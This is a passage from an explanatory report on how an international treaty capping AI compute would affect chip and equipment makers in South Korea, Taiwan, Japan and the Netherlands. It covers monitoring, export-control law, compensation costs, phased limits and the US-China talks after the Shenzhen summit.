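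Tokyo Electron's position is less clear because its coaters and etching machines also help make chips for phones and cars. If negotiators defined AI chip equipment to include every advanced etching machine, the treaty would slow the expansion of plants that have little to do with AI. If they included only EUV machines and specialised packaging tools, a government could stockpile other equipment before withdrawing. Japan would have a strong commercial reason to seek the narrower definition.

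Monitoring would cost TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix less than a cut in orders, but they might resist it to protect their secrets. A foundry holds the designs of customers that compete with each other, and a memory maker does not want rivals to learn how many of its HBM stacks work. A monitoring agency could reduce the risk by counting finished products and weighing materials without seeing the designs. It would need inspectors at both Samsung's memory plants and its foundries.

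### Countries outside the treaty

Under the treaty on the book's website, members may sell AI chips and the equipment for making them only to other members. Companies in other countries could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member countries, though the proposal suggests banning this too if necessary. A country that stayed out and built up its own chips could face a "protective response", which can include force. These terms are meant to make joining safer and more profitable than staying out.

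For SK hynix, the effect of the rule on non-members would depend mostly on whether China joined. If it did, the treaty could reopen a market for HBM that American controls closed in 2024, although Washington might keep its own ban. If it didn't, HBM sales there would remain banned, and ASML and Tokyo Electron could lose much of their remaining Chinese business, depending on how the treaty defined AI chip equipment.

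Taiwan is the hardest case. China might refuse to sign a treaty with it, and many governments do not recognise it as a state. But if the treaty treated Taiwan as a non-member, ASML could not sell TSMC any machines for making AI chips, and the most important AI chip factories in the world would be outside the inspection system.

There are ways around this problem. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory. It is not a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Chip inspectors could work under a similar arrangement. Taipei would still want a say in the rules, because otherwise China could help set limits for TSMC while Taiwan could not.

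If governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, the authors would have them stop AI chip production altogether. Inspectors would then check that plants had closed or made only other chips. The longer draft would halt production only at plants that could not be monitored. A total halt would be much worse for producers than a quota, because they would have no AI chips left to sell at higher prices. Refusing inspectors could lead to a halt, so TSMC and SK hynix would have good reason to cooperate once a treaty was in force.

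### Could the producers impose a limit themselves?

Some campaigners for a halt to superintelligence, including people linked to the London-based group ControlAI, want smaller powers to act without waiting for the United States and China. They propose that these countries form a coalition and restrict trade, including in things AI developers need, until the superpowers agree to stop. In theory, the four chip producers are the obvious countries to lead it.

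South Korea could have the fastest effect. Samsung and SK hynix earn 83% of the world's HBM revenue, and without their supply most new accelerators would lack memory once customers had used up their stocks. Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments might be able to restrict its output too. Dutch restrictions would take longer to have an effect, because chipmakers could keep using the EUV machines they already own. Existing data centres would keep running in every case, so producers could stop compute from growing but could not reduce it quickly.

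Withholding HBM would also cost much less than giving up all chip exports. Bernstein estimates the two Korean companies' HBM sales at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $65 billion a year at that pace. The loss would be larger than that, because data centres without accelerators also need less ordinary server memory. TSMC would lose sales too, whether or not Taiwan agreed with the decision.

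#### Legal powers

All four governments can restrict exports of particular goods on their own, according to a CSIS survey of the law in early 2025. The Netherlands used a clause in EU law that allows controls for public security, and Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Neither country needed permission from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control group that includes Russia, requires consensus and can take up to three years to add an item to its list.

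These powers have three large gaps. None of the four governments can control foreign-made goods the way the United States does under its foreign direct product rule. They can restrict ordinary goods because of how a buyer will use them, but mostly only when the use is military or involves weapons of mass destruction. Export laws also do not limit how many chips a factory may make or what a domestic data centre may do with them, so South Korea would probably need a new law to limit use at home.

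The first gap would let companies avoid a national restriction by producing elsewhere, as some Japanese chemical makers did after Japan restricted exports in 2019. Moving an HBM plant would take much longer than moving a chemical plant, but a permanent Korean limit would give Samsung and SK hynix a strong reason to try.

Governments can sometimes apply existing laws to new problems. In 2022 the US government decided that helping China make advanced chips could count as supporting weapons of mass destruction, so it required American citizens to get licences for such work. A Dutch or Japanese government that thought advanced AI could cause a comparable catastrophe might interpret its own law just as broadly, though courts and trading partners might disagree. World trade rules generally forbid export quotas but make exceptions for national security.

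#### American and Chinese pressure

American export rules can stop a foreign company from selling chips but cannot make it sell them. If Seoul withheld HBM, Washington would have to use other pressure. It could raise tariffs, block sales of the American tools and spare parts that Korean chip plants need, or question its promise to defend South Korea. Taiwan and Japan also depend on American protection, and the Dutch company ASML gets its light sources from its subsidiary in California.

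Withholding tools would also reduce the supply of the memory Washington wanted, so Washington could not use that threat for long without hurting American companies. Its threats about tariffs and defence are more believable. A government would have to be very frightened of AI to risk its security alliance over HBM, and a government that frightened would probably prefer to persuade Washington first.

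A worldwide refusal to sell HBM would slow the United States far more than China, because American controls already deny China the best accelerators. The US government would see the producers as helping China. In 2025 China made too few advanced AI chips to replace the missing supply, but Chinese chipmakers would gain customers and money to catch up.

The producers could respond by withholding equipment and spare parts from China too. China could then retaliate by restricting mineral exports, since it is the main refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency data reported in The Standard. Japan has already seen how quickly Beijing can restrict rare earths. The producers would be in conflict with two larger powers at once, and their companies would be among those hurt most.

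In a narrower, more realistic plan, the producers would keep selling but require buyers to accept inspections, location checks or limits on training as a condition of the export licence. Buyers short of chips would have good reason to agree, and producers would lose few sales. The four governments would need to adopt the same conditions, and the United States would at least have to tolerate them. If Washington wanted a limit too, the four governments' control of supply would make it much easier to enforce.

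### How much compensation would cost

South Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026. If a cap halved those exports for a year, the country would lose

0.5 × 12 × $62.98 billion ≈ $378 billion

The half is an assumption to illustrate the scale, not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that exports would otherwise have stayed at their record November level. On these assumptions, the loss would exceed all the tax the Korean government expected to collect in 2026 and be about 1,500 times the planned Pax Silica fund.

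If the companies made fewer chips, they would lose somewhat less than $378 billion in profit because their costs would also fall. SK hynix kept about 80% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter. If all Korean chip exporters had the same margin and their costs fell in line with production, they would lose about $300 billion in profit. If prices halved instead and production stayed the same, they would lose the full $378 billion.

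A fair payment might be much smaller than either figure. Half of November's exports is still about $31.5 billion, 82% more than South Korea earned from chips in November 2025. Producers might therefore be owed nothing under a treaty that guaranteed their 2025 income, but guaranteeing their 2026 income would be extremely expensive.

Producers would argue that they had built factories expecting the higher sales. Other governments could answer that memory prices rise and fall sharply anyway, and that a compensation fund should not pay for a fall that would have happened without a cap. In the Bank of Korea's worst scenario, which includes no cap, memory prices in 2028 are 51% below its main forecast.

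If companies expected compensation based on sales in the year before a treaty, they would ship as much as possible during the negotiations. The Montreal Protocol avoided some of this by basing its limits on production in 1986, the year before governments signed it. An AI treaty could use a year that ended before talks began.

#### Guaranteed purchases

Governments could instead promise to buy a minimum number of chips, but they would then have to store, destroy or monitor them. A stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would tempt a country thinking of leaving the treaty, and the chips would quickly become outdated.

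A guaranteed price would avoid the stockpile. If governments guarantee $8 for a unit of ordinary memory and the market price falls to $5, they pay the maker $3 for each unit it sells. They would need to limit the number of units covered, or makers would keep expanding and push the price down further at public expense.

A treaty could also let customers with long-term SK hynix contracts switch their HBM orders to ordinary memory, with governments covering part of the price difference. The companies would have to renegotiate each contract, but they already know one another's needs, and the cost would be much easier to estimate than SK hynix's lost profits.

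#### Phased limits

A gradual cap would give producers time to adjust, especially those that depend on growth. In a hypothetical example, data centres buy 50 units of computing power in a year, 40 to expand and 10 to replace old equipment. If a treaty froze their total computing power at once, sales would initially fall from 50 to 10. If it instead allowed expansion of 30 units the next year, then 20, then 10, then none, and replacement stayed at 10, sales would fall to 40, 30, 20 and finally 10.

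Equipment makers would gain most from the delay because it would give them time to finish orders and find other customers. But data centres would own 200 units by the end instead of 140, which is a serious drawback if the extra computing power is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares would be unlikely to accept the delay. They could more easily accept a gradual limit on ordinary uses of AI if the ban on large training runs took effect immediately, because demand from those uses would support chipmakers during the change.

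#### Making other chips

TSMC would struggle most to convert its AI packaging lines. Samsung and SK hynix can move wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, but this could affect prices significantly. If a company uses a fifth of its DRAM wafers for HBM and switches them all to ordinary DRAM, it makes a quarter more ordinary DRAM than before.

Governments could pay companies to close some lines permanently, so that conversion did not cause a glut. They could also pay for retraining and new packaging equipment. These payments would favour companies over their workers unless governments attached conditions. For example, if a grant to Samsung did not count as operating profit, it could protect shareholders while chip workers still missed the profit threshold for their special bonus.

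#### Who would pay

The Montreal fund mainly helped developing countries, but South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands are rich. Taxpayers elsewhere would probably object to compensating companies that had just made record profits. South Korea could pay part of its adjustment costs itself if its planned Future Fund saved enough of the tax revenue from the boom.

A cap would make permits to use large amounts of compute valuable, so governments could also raise money by auctioning them. Most of the money would go to countries with many data centres, above all the United States and China. South Korea or Taiwan would receive a share only if those countries agreed to send it, and the producers would have the best chance of getting that promise before they let inspectors into their plants.

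### The US-China talks after Shenzhen

The United States and China have not publicly discussed a bargain of this size. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting relayed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Bessent hoped the two countries would agree at the coming summit on how to send such warnings and share methods for testing advanced AI.

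President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that week that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government announced a limit on compute. Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle AI at the surrounding Asia-Pacific summit, although he also said AI needed careful watching.

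Some American politicians want much more. After the summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump would probably veto such a law, and it would not bind China.

Trade could pull the talks in the opposite direction. Before the summit, observers expected the United States and China to consider exchanging Chinese rare earths for American AI technology, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Such a deal could mean more chip sales to China and more work for TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix. The two countries have no deadline for agreeing on a limit on AI, but their tariff truce runs until 10 January 2027, which gives them a deadline for a trade agreement.
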